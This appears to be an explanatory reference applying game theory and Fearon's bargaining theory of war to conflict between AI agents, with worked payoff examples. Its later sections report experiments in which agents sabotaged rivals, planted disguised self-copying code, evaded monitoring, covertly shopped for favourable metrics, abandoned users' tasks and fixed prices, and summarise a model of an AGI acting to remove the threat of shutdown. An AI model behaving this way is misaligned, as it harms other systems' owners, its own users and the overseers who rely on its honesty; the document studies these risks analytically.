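# Decentralised defence and interdependence among AI systems: when cooperation is the cheapest strategy

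## When cooperating costs less than fighting

AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, have begun to trade, negotiate and run equipment for the firms and people who deploy them. As their number grows, they encounter other agents that often have different owners and goals, with no common authority to settle disputes. Researchers study these encounters with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which groups of agents fail: agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can end up in conflict, and agents that should compete can collude.

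Agents that care only about their own goals might still do better by cooperating than by fighting. One possible reason is decentralised defence, in which many separately controlled systems provide protection with no single defender or enforcer. Another is interdependence, in which each system loses something it values if another is damaged or withdraws. Both change the value of an attack to the attacker.

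In a hypothetical case, system A plans routes for a freight company and system B forecasts demand for an electricity supplier. Their owners' only connection is that both rent time on the same pool of processors, which nobody supervises from day to day. A and B can split the pool equally, or either can try to take all of it by flooding the other with requests or corrupting its jobs. A's only reason to attack B would be to get the processors B is using.

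### A single encounter

Suppose first that A and B share the pool for one hour and never meet again. Each cell below gives A's gain and then B's, each measured by that system's own goals.

| | B divides | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A divides** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A attacks** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

To cooperate is to act so that all the parties to an interaction do better than if each pursued only its immediate gain. Dividing the pool is cooperation in this sense, even if it is bad for a third firm waiting for processor time. To defect is to take an immediate gain that leaves the other party worse off.

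If B divides, A gets 3 by attacking and 2 by dividing. If B attacks, A gets 1 by attacking and 0 by dividing. Attacking is better by one point either way, and B is in the same position. Both therefore attack and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed such games at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name, with a story about two prisoners and a prosecutor's offer. Mutual attack is also this game's only equilibrium, that is, the only set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone.

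According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, each player has to know only its own payoffs, so A can reach its conclusion without knowing what B wants. Nobody has to compare A's points with B's either. The dilemma remains even if only one side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. If B would rather divide than attack a peaceful A, but would rather fight than be the only one disabled, B will still expect an attack and fight, provided it knows A's payoffs and knows that A is rational. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models the same four payoffs as in the table and instructed them to maximise their own points. The recent models among them nearly always defected in the single game.

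### When the encounter repeats

Two systems, A and B, that rent from the same provider will probably meet again every few hours or sooner. If A attacks, B can retaliate later, so A has to take that into account before attacking.

This works only if neither side knows when the sharing will end. If both knew that the hundredth hour was the last, both would attack in that hour because they would have no future peace to protect. Expecting that, they would also attack in the ninety-ninth hour, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier hour. Game theorists avoid this problem by assuming a fixed probability, called the continuation probability δ, that each round is followed by another.

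Let B play what they call the grim trigger: divide until A attacks, and from then on attack in every round. If A always divides, it expects

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

If A attacks now, it gets 3 once and then 1 in every later round, because B never cooperates again:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) shows that dividing is at least as good when 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ. So cooperation pays when

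δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2.

The numerator is the extra payoff A gets from attacking a peaceful partner instead of cooperating, and the denominator is the difference between the attack payoff and the payoff of permanent conflict. By attacking, A gains one point now and loses one point in each later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), which is one when δ is 1/2, so the gain and the expected loss are equal there. At δ = 0.8, A can expect four more rounds, and peace is worth 10 against 7 for an attack. A larger attack payoff raises the threshold, so if disabling B were worth 5 instead of 3, the threshold would be (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 3/4.

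B's threat is credible because, once A has attacked and each expects the other to keep attacking for ever, attacking is B's best reply. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, note that tit for tat, the better-known strategy of copying the other player's last move, lacks this credibility.

They also warn against relying too much on repetition, because some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once. The same is true for A and B if A can permanently disable B. B then plays no further rounds, so nobody carries out the threat and a high δ gives no protection. The threshold of 1/2 therefore applies only if the victim survives the attack or someone else punishes the attacker. Even in repeated games, cooperation can be fragile. Conitzer and Moon modelled players on a social network, where word of a defection travels from neighbour to neighbour, and found that a gradual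 change in the parameters could make the largest group able to sustain cooperation drop suddenly from everybody to nobody.

It is unclear whether language models respond to δ as the formula predicts. Tewolde and colleagues tried values of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and saw no real effect on cooperation. All three values are above 1/2, so the experiment did not test the threshold, but the result hints that the models were not very sensitive to how long the game was likely to last.

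### Why universal attack remains stable

A δ above 1/2 makes peace possible without making it certain. Let A and B each choose one of two plans for the whole series of rounds, the grim trigger or attacking always, with δ at 0.6. A's expected totals are then:

| | B plays the trigger | B always attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays the trigger** | 5 | 1.5 |
| **A always attacks** | 4.5 | 2.5 |

A does best to play the trigger if its partner plays it, and to attack if its partner always attacks. This makes the game a stag hunt, or assurance game, in which each player does best to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. The name "stag hunt" comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can take a deer only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Skyrms (2001) makes the same conversion in *The Stag Hunt*, with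 every payoff one point higher, and concludes that the prospect of future dealings turns the problem of cooperation into one of trust without solving it.

Whether A should cooperate depends on p, its estimate of the probability that B plays the trigger. If A plays it too, A gains half a point when B does and loses one point when B does not, so A should cooperate only if p is at least 2/3. With these payoffs, the condition for any δ from 1/2 upwards is p ≥ (1 − δ)/δ. A would have to be certain of B at δ = 1/2, but a one-in-four chance is enough at 0.8, and one in nine at 0.9. A longer future therefore lets A cooperate despite more doubt about B. This is perhaps its more useful effect, since two systems with different owners will rarely be sure of each other.

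But if everyone expects attack, no one gains by being the first to stop attacking. Tewolde and colleagues point out that each device they study can support full cooperation in equilibrium, but that everyone defecting unconditionally is also an equilibrium under each. Simple learning programs tend to end up in mutual defection, as standard learning algorithms did when they played repeated games against each other in the experiments that Conitzer and Oesterheld review.

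There are also many equilibria between full peace and full war. If A and B are patient, they could sustain an even split of the pool or one that favours either side, each backed by the threat of a fight. If each side's designers build for the split that suits their own system, the two plans may be incompatible, and the result can be bad for both.

Skyrms first finds that selection alone does not move a population out of universal hare hunting, the counterpart of universal attack. He uses the replicator dynamics, a model in which strategies that earn more become more common. Where nearly everyone hunts hare, hare hunting earns the most, and the few stag hunters disappear. Rare random changes of strategy occasionally let the population escape, but it spends almost all its time playing the strategy an agent would choose if it thought its partner equally likely to choose either one. In Skyrms's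 hunt that strategy is hare hunting. For A and B it depends on δ. By the formula above, it is attack below δ = 2/3 and cooperation above it, so random changes ought to help cooperation in a long enough relationship, at least while the trigger and constant attack are the only plans available.

Letting agents choose their partners does more to promote cooperation. Skyrms and Robin Pemantle studied agents that return more often to partners with whom they have done well. Stag hunters come to meet mainly other stag hunters. If agents also copy whoever is earning most, but do so slowly compared with how fast they change partners, the hare hunters gradually become stag hunters. If each agent instead makes the best reply to its last partner, the population splits permanently into two groups that never interact. Cooperation is harder in larger groups. If a joint project needs all of twenty other agents,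 and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of doing its part, the project succeeds only about 36 per cent of the time.

### The attack ledger

The games above pack everything about a fight into four numbers. To see what defence, detection or dependence contributes, it helps to separate the parts. The attack ledger does this. It is this reference's own bookkeeping and not an established model. An attack pays if

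sG − C − dF − L > 0,

where s is the chance that the attack succeeds, G the gain if it does, C the cost of attacking, d the chance of detection, F the penalty that follows detection, and L the value of the cooperation that the attacker loses. All the values are those of the attacker.

Suppose A reckons its chance of disabling B at 0.6 and values the whole pool at 100 more than its half. The attack costs 10 to mount. There is a 0.3 chance that someone traces it to A, and then A loses 50, say through a forfeited deposit. Whatever A was getting out of its peaceful dealings with B was worth 20. The sum is 60 − 10 − 15 − 20 = 15, and A attacks. Now change one term at a time:

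| Change | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 − 10 − 15 − 20 | +15 |
| s falls to 0.4 | 40 − 10 − 15 − 20 | −5 |
| d rises to 0.7 | 60 − 10 − 35 − 20 | −5 |
| L rises to 40 | 60 − 10 − 15 − 40 | −5 |

Any one of the three changes is enough to make peace the better choice. Defence lowers s, and usually raises C as well, because a harder target takes more effort to attack. Monitoring raises d, as do commitments that others can check, because both make a breach easier to detect. Sanctions raise F. Mutual dependence raises L. For example, if A's lorries are electric and A schedules their charging using B's demand forecasts, disabling B ruins A's plans. Reputation also raises L, since systems that were not involved in the attack may refuse to deal with A afterwards.

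Some terms affect A's expected payoff more than others. In this example, lowering the chance of success by 0.1 reduces the payoff by 10 points, while raising the chance of detection by 0.1 reduces it by 5. The model multiplies the chance of detection by the penalty, so neither deters A without the other. With a penalty of only 10, A would attack even if it were certain to be caught, and would still come out 20 points ahead. L is not multiplied by the chance of detection, because a disabled B supplies no forecasts whether or not anyone learns who disabled it. The share of L that comes from reputation does depend on someone finding out, so a more detailed model would multiply that share by d.

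The repeated game is the special case in which s is 1, G is the one extra point, C and F are 0, and L is A's expected later loss of one point per round, which totals δ/(1 − δ). A then gains by attacking exactly when δ is below 1/2.

The ledger is limited because it compares attacking only with a peace in which B behaves as before. If A fears that B will attack first, holding back also carries a risk. Suppose A would lose 40 in such an attack and could prevent it by striking now. With the ledger at −5, a one-in-eight chance of B attacking is enough to bring A back to the break-even point. Such fear is only one of the reasons agents fight despite the losses. B may also react to A's preparations by hardening its defences or making preparations of its own, which changes s and C while A is still calculating.

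The ledger also assumes that an agent weighs its likely gains and losses correctly. If A believes s is 0.6 when it is really 0.4, it will attack and, on average, end up worse off. Some agents may hardly calculate at all. *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, a Cooperative AI Foundation essay on how to test agents for cooperation, describes the language-model agents of around 2025 as not very strategic or goal-oriented, and as strongly swayed by how a situation is worded. If such an agent doesn't attack, its reasons may be unrelated to penalties, and a more strategic agent might attack in the same situation. This objection has probably weakened since. When Tewolde and colleagues examined the written reasoning of newer models, most decisions rested at least partly on maximising the model's own return. But the models had been instructed to do that, and an agent in ordinary use may have quite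 different instructions.

### Making cooperation pay and making agents want it

Every change in the ledger leaves A's goals the same. A still wants the whole pool, but taking it would now leave A worse off than cooperating. A cooperation mechanism is a change of this kind. It alters the setting of an interaction so that cooperation becomes an equilibrium, without changing what the agents want. The alternative is to change what a model wants, by instructing or training it to care about the other party or about keeping its word.

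Designers of open systems, in which anyone may enter an agent, have a practical reason to prefer mechanisms, since they do not control the agents. The operator of the processor pool can set quotas, keep logs and demand deposits, but it cannot retrain the freight company's software. Tewolde and colleagues call their approach "morality-agnostic" and observe that prompting or training for good conduct works only where users and model providers choose to do it. In a single encounter, anyone who declines collects 3 from someone who complies. Hammond and colleagues likewise doubt that altering agents' objectives will help much where private, self-interested developers build the agents independently. They add that an agent's loyalty to its owner does not prevent conflict when the owners' interests diverge. For example, A could attack B precisely because it serves the freight company faithfully.

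Agents whose goals are almost right can also produce bad outcomes. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two agents that jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality level from 0 to 7, and the quality of the service is the lower of the two. Each agent's payoff is that quality plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level, or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each receives 9, but an agent that drops to 6 receives 6 + 4 = 10. The other then does best by choosing 5, and each keeps gaining by going one level below the other until both reach 0, the game's only equilibrium. There, each agent receives 2 and the people they serve get the worst possible service, even though both agents' goals were close to those people's own.

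An agent's goals still affect how well incentives work. Its patience is part of what it wants, and it affects the threshold just as δ does. If A values each later hour at only 0.6 of the one before, then a continuation probability of 0.8 counts for 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the grim trigger no longer deters it. Hammond and colleagues also think that developers could at least train out dispositions that contribute to conflict, such as vengefulness or a habit of seeing every gain to another as a loss. There is also a good argument for relying on goals where incentives have gaps. The Cooperative AI Foundation distinguishes agents that follow a norm to escape the consequences of breaking it from agents that follow it without any such calculation. The first kind is safe only while its surroundings enforce the norm. If the pool's logs go down for a night and A knows it, d falls to 0, and in the worked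 example the attack that earned 15 now earns 30.

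## Why capable agents fight when both would lose by it

In the worked example of the attack ledger, A gains 15 by attacking B. If B gave A extra processor time worth 16 to A, A would gain more by accepting it than by attacking. B would also be better off, because it would lose 60 on average from an attack that succeeds six times in ten, if it values its own half at 100. A profitable attack is therefore not enough to explain a fight, because something must also keep the two systems from making this deal.

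### The bargaining range

Political scientists face the same puzzle about states. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would be better off agreeing beforehand to roughly the outcome the war would have produced. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks what could stop rational leaders from reaching such an agreement.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, such as a month's use of the whole processor pool. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking everything, and the fight costs each of them 10 whoever wins. Each therefore expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from fighting. Any division that gives A more than 40 and less than 60 is better for both than a fight, and this interval is called the bargaining range. In general, if A wins with probability p and fighting costs the two sides c_A and c_B, as shares of the prize, the range for A's share runs from p − c_A to p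 + c_B.

The width of the range is the sum of the two sides' costs of fighting, so a more destructive fight leaves more room for a deal. In Fearon's own example each side pays 20, and the range runs from 30 to 70. If one side is stronger, the range shifts but doesn't close. If A would win eight out of ten fights, the deals that beat fighting give A between 70 and 90. B will dislike all of these deals, but it would do worse in a fight.

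The result assumes that the prize is divisible and that neither side prefers a gamble to a certain share of the same average value. A side that dislikes risk accepts even less than 40, which widens the range. Fearon thinks few state leaders have been compulsive gamblers, but he was describing people who rose to power and wished to keep it. An AI system's attitude to risk depends on how its developers trained it, and could be quite different.

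### Secrets and bluffing

Suppose A and B each believe that they would win seven fights in ten. Each then expects 60 from fighting, after costs, and will accept no less in a settlement, but the two demands add up to 120 and the prize is only 100. No settlement can satisfy both sides when their estimates of victory add up to more than one plus the combined costs of fighting, measured as a share of the prize. Here the estimates add up to 1.4, and the limit is 1.2 because the costs are 0.2 of the prize.

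Two fully rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so on Fearon's account a disagreement of this kind must arise because one side knows something the other doesn't. Both would gain by revealing what they know, but each also wants a good share of the prize, which gives it a reason to exaggerate its strength. B will make any announcement that would lead A to reduce its demand, whether or not it is true, so A learns nothing from it. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the warning had little effect because German leaders expected some bluster from St Petersburg.

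Two agents that agree on who would probably win can still fight if one doesn't know how much damage the other would suffer. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a fight. A makes a final offer, which B accepts unless it would do better by fighting. A would suffer 10 in damage from a fight. A knows that B would suffer 10 if it has backups and 40 if it doesn't, and thinks the two equally likely. If A demands 60, B accepts in either case. If A demands 90, B accepts only if it has no backups. Otherwise they fight, and A gets 50 − 10 = 40 on average. The larger demand is therefore worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 = 65 to A, so A makes it and risks an even chance of a fight. B could say that it has backups, but A would have no reason to believe it, because B would say so either way.

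Sometimes an agent could prove its strength, but doing so would weaken it. Suppose A has found an undisclosed flaw in B's software that would let A disable B. A could show B the flaw to justify asking for a larger share, but B would then repair it and A would lose its advantage. Japan was in a similar position before its war with Russia in 1904. Its chief of staff put Japan's chances of winning at fifty-fifty, while Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. Japan could not correct them without revealing how it planned to fight.

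A side can show its strength by taking an action that a weaker side would not dare to take. States mobilise troops for this reason, and B might crash one of A's less important jobs. Such signals are credible because they risk starting a fight, so using them to avoid a fight sometimes causes one.

### Deals that one side will want to break

A and B can also fight when neither has secrets. Without an authority to enforce agreements, a deal lasts only while both sides want to keep it.

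Fearon compares states that could gain by striking first with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that whichever of A and B attacks first wins with probability 0.65. A must then receive at least 65 − 10 = 55 to leave B alone, and B must receive the same to leave A alone, but there is only 100 to share. Both sides still prefer some peaceful divisions to war, but under each of these at least one side gains by attacking first. This happens whenever the difference between a side's chances of winning when it strikes first and when it strikes second is larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Here the difference is 0.30 and the combined losses are 0.20.

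Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often been enough to cause a war by itself. European leaders in 1914 thought this advantage was large, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thinks it more often narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept, so that bluffing or some other difficulty can then lead to war. The problem may be worse for software, since an attack can be over before the victim's owner notices it.

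Shifting power is a more common problem. Suppose the pool is worth 100 a month for three months, and the winner of a fight keeps it for the remaining months. A and B are evenly matched this month, but next month A's owner will install a stronger model, after which A would win nine fights in ten. If B attacks now, it expects 0.5 × 300 − 10 = 140. If it waits, A can give it at most the whole pool this month, worth 100. B could expect only 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 10 from fighting over the last two months, so A will offer it only about that much for them. Waiting is therefore worth at most about 110 to B, which is less than it expects from attacking now, so it attacks.

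A also expects 140 from a fight this month, so both would do better with a promise of 150 each over the three months. A would make that promise today, but B knows that by next month A would gain by breaking it. B attacks because it expects to do worse in peace than in a fight, even if it has no fear that A will ever attack.

Fearon's version of the model has no last month. B attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

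where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, c is B's cost of fighting as a share of one month's prize, and δ is the weight that each side gives to the next month relative to the present one. With δ close to 1 the right-hand side is nearly zero, so almost any expected rise in A's strength is enough. Patience made cooperation easier in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Here it makes a declining party readier to attack, because more of what it cares about lies in the months when it will be weak. A could sometimes save the peace by giving up part of its future strength, for instance by sharing the new model with B.

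*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) applies related reasoning to people and an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities roughly as broad as a person's. In its model, an AGI that values each future step about 99 per cent as much as the one before has a strong incentive to remove the threat of a shutdown, even at a 1 per cent chance per step. If the AGI loses nothing by attempting a takeover, a rational policymaker will foresee the attempt and act first, so no stable cooperative equilibrium exists. That conclusion does not apply to an AGI that stands to lose by fighting.

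### Prizes that cannot be shared

The remaining explanation is that some prizes cannot be divided. Two agents might be told to rewrite the same program in different languages, or each might need sole administrative control of the same machine. If the only possible shares are 0 and 100, no split falls between 40 and 60.

Fearon finds this explanation the weakest, since the parties can usually make a prize divisible. One side can pay the other, or they can take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts without a war. For A and B, a fair coin toss is worth 50 each, while fighting is worth 40 each. But the loser of the toss gets 0 by accepting the result and 40 by fighting. The toss prevents a fight only if something makes the loser accept the result, so the problem is largely one of commitment.

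### When advanced AI systems would fight

Fearon wrote about states. For advanced AI systems, three conditions cover the ways in which conflict could continue:

| Condition | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict is not costly by the systems' own lights | No available outcome is better than fighting for all of them | Each wants the other to suffer |
| Their capabilities are insufficient | They can fight, but cannot prove what they know or bind themselves | A cannot show B that its next version will honour a deal |
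| They have the capabilities but do not use them | Disclosure or commitment is possible, but risky or too late | B will not open its code to A for fear of exposing a flaw |

Harm to people gives AI systems a reason to avoid a fight only if their goals take that harm into account. Two trading agents could wreck a market in a fight that leaves neither worse off by its own goals. The public would lose, but there may be no bargain that both agents would prefer to fighting.

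An AI system could also become able to start a conflict before it has the means to avoid one. Proving to another agent how it will behave may be computationally hard, however capable both agents are. Technical measures such as letting a rival check its code would help, but they are most dangerous to adopt when several systems are gaining power quickly, because the first system to allow inspection may be harmed.

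Developers could also build an agent that faithfully pursues its owner's aims but cannot make credible promises. Such an agent would enter fights that its owner, on reflection, would never have approved. By the time the owner notices, it may be too late to change the design.

### Races to commit first

An ability to make binding commitments can itself cause a fight. Suppose A can bind itself, irrevocably and in B's sight, to fight unless it gets 55 of the 100. B then does best to take 45, because a fight would bring it 40. B could have done the same to A. If both commit before seeing what the other has done, their demands add up to 110 and they fight:

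| | B stays flexible | B commits to 55 |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 50, 50 | 45, 55 |
| **A commits to 55** | 55, 45 | 40, 40 |

Each side does best to commit if the other stays flexible and to stay flexible if the other commits. Neither can safely wait to see what the other does, because the other could then commit first. If they cannot observe each other and both follow the same plan, the only equilibrium is for each to commit with probability 1/2, so both commit and fight a quarter of the time.

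Committing to larger demands makes fighting much more likely. With a demand of 59, giving way is worth 41, only one point more than fighting. In equilibrium, each side's probability of committing rises to 0.9, so they fight 81 per cent of the time, even though the bargaining range is as wide as before and both sides know exactly where it lies.

Because going first is an advantage, an agent may bind itself before it has learned who else is in the dispute or what they consider fair. It may even prefer not to read its rival's messages, because a threat cannot influence an agent that never receives it. AI systems might find such commitments easier to make than people do. A system that could rewrite its own goals and let others see the result could make itself truly prefer fighting to accepting less than 59.

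### Spite

Better commitments and fuller disclosure can help only agents that prefer a deal to a fight. Suppose A and B each value a point lost by the other as much as two points gained for themselves. An even split then gives each of them 50 − 2 × 50 = −50, while a fight gives each 40 − 2 × 40 = −40, so both prefer to fight. Each would need at least 53⅓ points of the prize to accept peace, so no division satisfies both, even if they understand each other perfectly and keep every promise.

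If only A has this attitude, the two can still make a deal by giving A a larger share, since A needs 53⅓ and B will settle for anything above 40. A's spite narrows the range of possible deals from 20 points to 6⅔, and in this example the range closes only if both sides are spiteful enough. An agent that valued fighting itself would be harder to deal with, because no share would replace the fight.

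Developers are unlikely to choose such preferences on purpose, but training could produce them if it rewards an agent for beating its opponents rather than for doing well. The agent then gains as much from hurting an opponent as from helping itself. Such training might also produce a preference for risk, which makes fighting more attractive too.

### Would greater intelligence end the fighting?

An optimist can answer that very capable agents will find a deal that avoids a fight. They will estimate their chances better than human military planners can, search through more possible agreements and see more clearly what they would lose by fighting. This argument has some force, because much human conflict probably comes from error. Greater intelligence should reduce the wars that Fearon sets aside as failures of reasoning, which begin because leaders believe their own propaganda or because their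 analysts cannot cope with a complicated world.

Greater intelligence does less about the causes described above. Fearon's states already calculate perfectly, and they still fight. In the three-month example, a cleverer B would see more clearly that A will break its promise, and a cleverer A would be better at both discovering a weakness and concealing one. For intelligence to help, it would have to give agents something more specific, such as a way to prove a claim without revealing a secret, or a promise that they cannot later break. Agents may well develop these, but both sides need them before the dispute begins. If an agent learns to disable its rivals before it learns to reassure them, the time in between is dangerous, and greater general capability does not determine which it learns first.

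### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports an experiment that directly tested how language-model agents handle such a dispute. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. In each episode, three copies of one model were assigned to move the same server program from Python to another language. Each copy was given a different target language, so only one could succeed, and at first none had any information about the others. The researchers observed each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

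Every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and began to sabotage them while protecting its own work. Agents shut rivals out of the machine, ran programs that repeatedly stopped rivals' processes, and planted harmful code that looked like another agent's. Some of this code copied itself. One agent planned to disguise its program as a rival's version so that the rival's monitoring would leave it alone.

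Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up and refused to take part, and by truce if all agreed on a way to stop. The rest never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce most often, in 98 per cent of its runs. Most runs with the oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or did not settle. With Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models, most of the runs that settled did so within two hours.

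In many of the truces, the agents realised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They left apologies in files or code comments, removed what they had planted and asked for a human to decide. This suggests that much of the fighting fits the third row of the table. The agents could have written to one another as soon as they noticed the interference, but many attacked first. Fearon's states have a reason to hide what they want, whereas these agents mostly seem to have misread the situation. Anthropic suspects that the older models escalated because they repeatedly failed to consider what the others were trying to do.

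In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 used a tournament to settle a dispute over a codebase they could not divide. They measured how fast the program ran in each language and let the winner keep the codebase. The agent working in Rust expected to win. It looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The tournament served the same purpose as the coin toss, and the losers accepted the result although nothing obvious forced them to. In doing so they abandoned what their users had asked for, which an owner might not regard as a success. Agreement between agents can also do more harm to outsiders than this. In the same study, agents playing competing sellers fixed prices.

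The more capable models were not consistently more peaceful. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out before reaching a truce, and in some runs they won by force, then reversed the victory and made peace. The 98 per cent figure counts these runs as truces because it measures only how runs ended. If a lockout did permanent damage, a later truce would come too late to prevent it. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can resort to force sooner. But Mythos 5 ended in a truce far more often than the oldest models, so the results don't show that capability makes agents warlike.

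It is also uncertain why Mythos 5 made peace. A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, leaves open whether the behaviour emerged by itself or Anthropic deliberately trained for cooperation. If training produced it, the 98 per cent figure is weak evidence of what other capable models would do.

The experiment is also limited because it used three copies of one model. An agent that offers a truce to its own copy has a partner with the same habits, which probably finds the same terms reasonable. Such copies can be very alike. In another Anthropic test, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a new branch of their code. Similarity does not always help, however. When copies played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, they all adopted one strategy and then all defected at the same moment. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary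 use to vary more, because they will have different histories and many will not be Claude models.

Copies are also equally strong, so none of the three had reason to fear that another would soon outgrow it, and the experiment could not test Fearon's account of shifting power. The experiment also did not pair Mythos 5 with an agent like Opus 4.6, which might have kept escalating while Mythos 5 wrote its apology. An agent that wants a truce with such an opponent must first keep its own access to the machine.

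## Defence spread across many systems

In the attack ledger, defence lowers s, the chance of success, and raises C, the cost of attacking. Suppose B hardens its software so that A's chance drops from 0.6 to 0.5 and A's cost rises from 10 to 20. The sum falls from +15 in the worked example to 50 − 20 − 15 − 20 = −5, so A leaves B alone, even though an attack would still succeed half the time. At a cost of 20, A needs a chance of 0.55 to break even, so B only has to keep A's chance below that.

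The ledger leaves out what B gives up for its protection and how B's preparations look to A, which may be unable to tell whether B is getting ready to defend itself or to attack.

### The balance between attack and defence

States have the same difficulty, which political scientists call the security dilemma. When one state arms for its own safety, its neighbours may feel less safe and arm in turn. In 1978 Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The technology researcher Eric Drexler summarises the argument in *Coercive Cooperation*. The world is most dangerous when attack has the advantage and the two kinds of weapon look alike, and safest when defence has the advantage and they look different.

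Software can be purely defensive or also useful for attack. If system B acquires a program that finds flaws in code, system A can't tell whether B will use it to repair its own code or to break into A's. If B divides its jobs into sealed compartments, so that a break-in to one does not spread to the rest, A has no reason to worry.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the advantage can shift between attackers and defenders simply because both sides invest more. A wall along half a border achieves little, since the attacker goes round it, but a wall twice as long may stop the attack. Writers on strategy often treat the advantage instead as a fixed property of a weapon or an era.

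Their model of software works in a similar way. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds x of them at random, and the defender separately finds and repairs y. Security engineers call a flaw that the attacker knows and the defender does not a zero-day. On average the attacker ends up with

x × (N − y)/N

of them. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the numbers are:

| Flaws each side finds | 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
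|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-days the attacker holds, on average | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0 |

If a system has ten flaws and the attacker and defender each find the same number, more searching by both sides helps the attacker until each has found five, because they mostly find different flaws. Beyond five, it helps the defender, because fewer flaws remain that the defender hasn't found. However, the defender may have to search well past five to be safe. If a single flaw is enough to get in, finding nine gives little safety, because an attacker that has also found nine has a 90% chance of having found the one the defender missed.

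Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. First, a defender that fully covers one point must be able to stop an attack there. Second, with enough investment, the defender must be able to cover every point. Third, below that level of investment, there must be gaps to exploit. Fourth, an attack that fails at every point must fail as a whole. Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors would get in each other's way before they covered every path. More missiles on both sides would then keep helping the attacker. Software meets the second condition only if defenders find flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

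Better defences do not always help. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one, because they then need large arsenals to deter each other, and any war is large too. If AI systems resemble these states, going from very poor defences to mediocre ones could leave their owners worse off.

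### Software flaws in 2026

In the August 2026 study, Anthropic had 45 agents running Mythos Preview look for flaws in 15 open-source projects, with a shared forum and a separate agent to judge whether each reported flaw was genuine and new. The group found 266 flaws. Agents that searched assigned parts of the code without communicating found 21, using about a quarter as much computation. Only 12 flaws were on both lists.

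The group's method was less than twelve times better, because about half of its finds lay outside the directories assigned to the other agents, and inside them the two methods found roughly as many flaws for the same computation. The small overlap between their finds matters more for the balance between attack and defence. If a defender had run the group and repaired everything it found, an attacker using the simpler method would still have had nine unrepaired flaws to exploit. With the roles reversed, the attacker would have had 254. Garfinkel and Dafoe had thought that automated tools might find the same flaws as each other more often than people do, which would help defenders. Here two searches with the same model found mostly different flaws, partly because they looked in different places.

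The group also kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, so defenders of those programs are probably still some way from finding them all. But the test can't show whether AI currently favours attack or defence, because Anthropic counted discoveries, not repairs or break-ins. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses the simpler method defensively to search open-source software, but an attacker could use either method.

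### A race between attack and defence

Timing matters as much as skill, since a defence finished a day late is useless. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built their lag-attack-defence model around this fact to study whether the first AGI to seek power would end up alone or have to share the world with others.

Let A be the first such system and B the second. Each goes through a takeoff, which begins when the system comes into existence and ends when it is acting on its own and can plan an attack or a defence. B's takeoff begins some time after A's, and this delay is the lag. A attacks as soon as it can, and B is safe only if it has completed a defence by then. Measured from the start of A's takeoff, A attacks after

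takeoff time + attack time,

and B is ready after

lag + takeoff time + defence time.

The model gives both systems the same takeoff time, so it cancels out. A prevails if

attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose A needs 30 days to prepare an attack and B needs 10 to prepare a defence. If B starts 15 days after A, it is ready on day 25, five days before A can attack. With a lag of 25 days, B is not ready until day 35, five days after A attacks. B loses if the lag is longer than 20 days, even though defending takes a third as long as attacking.

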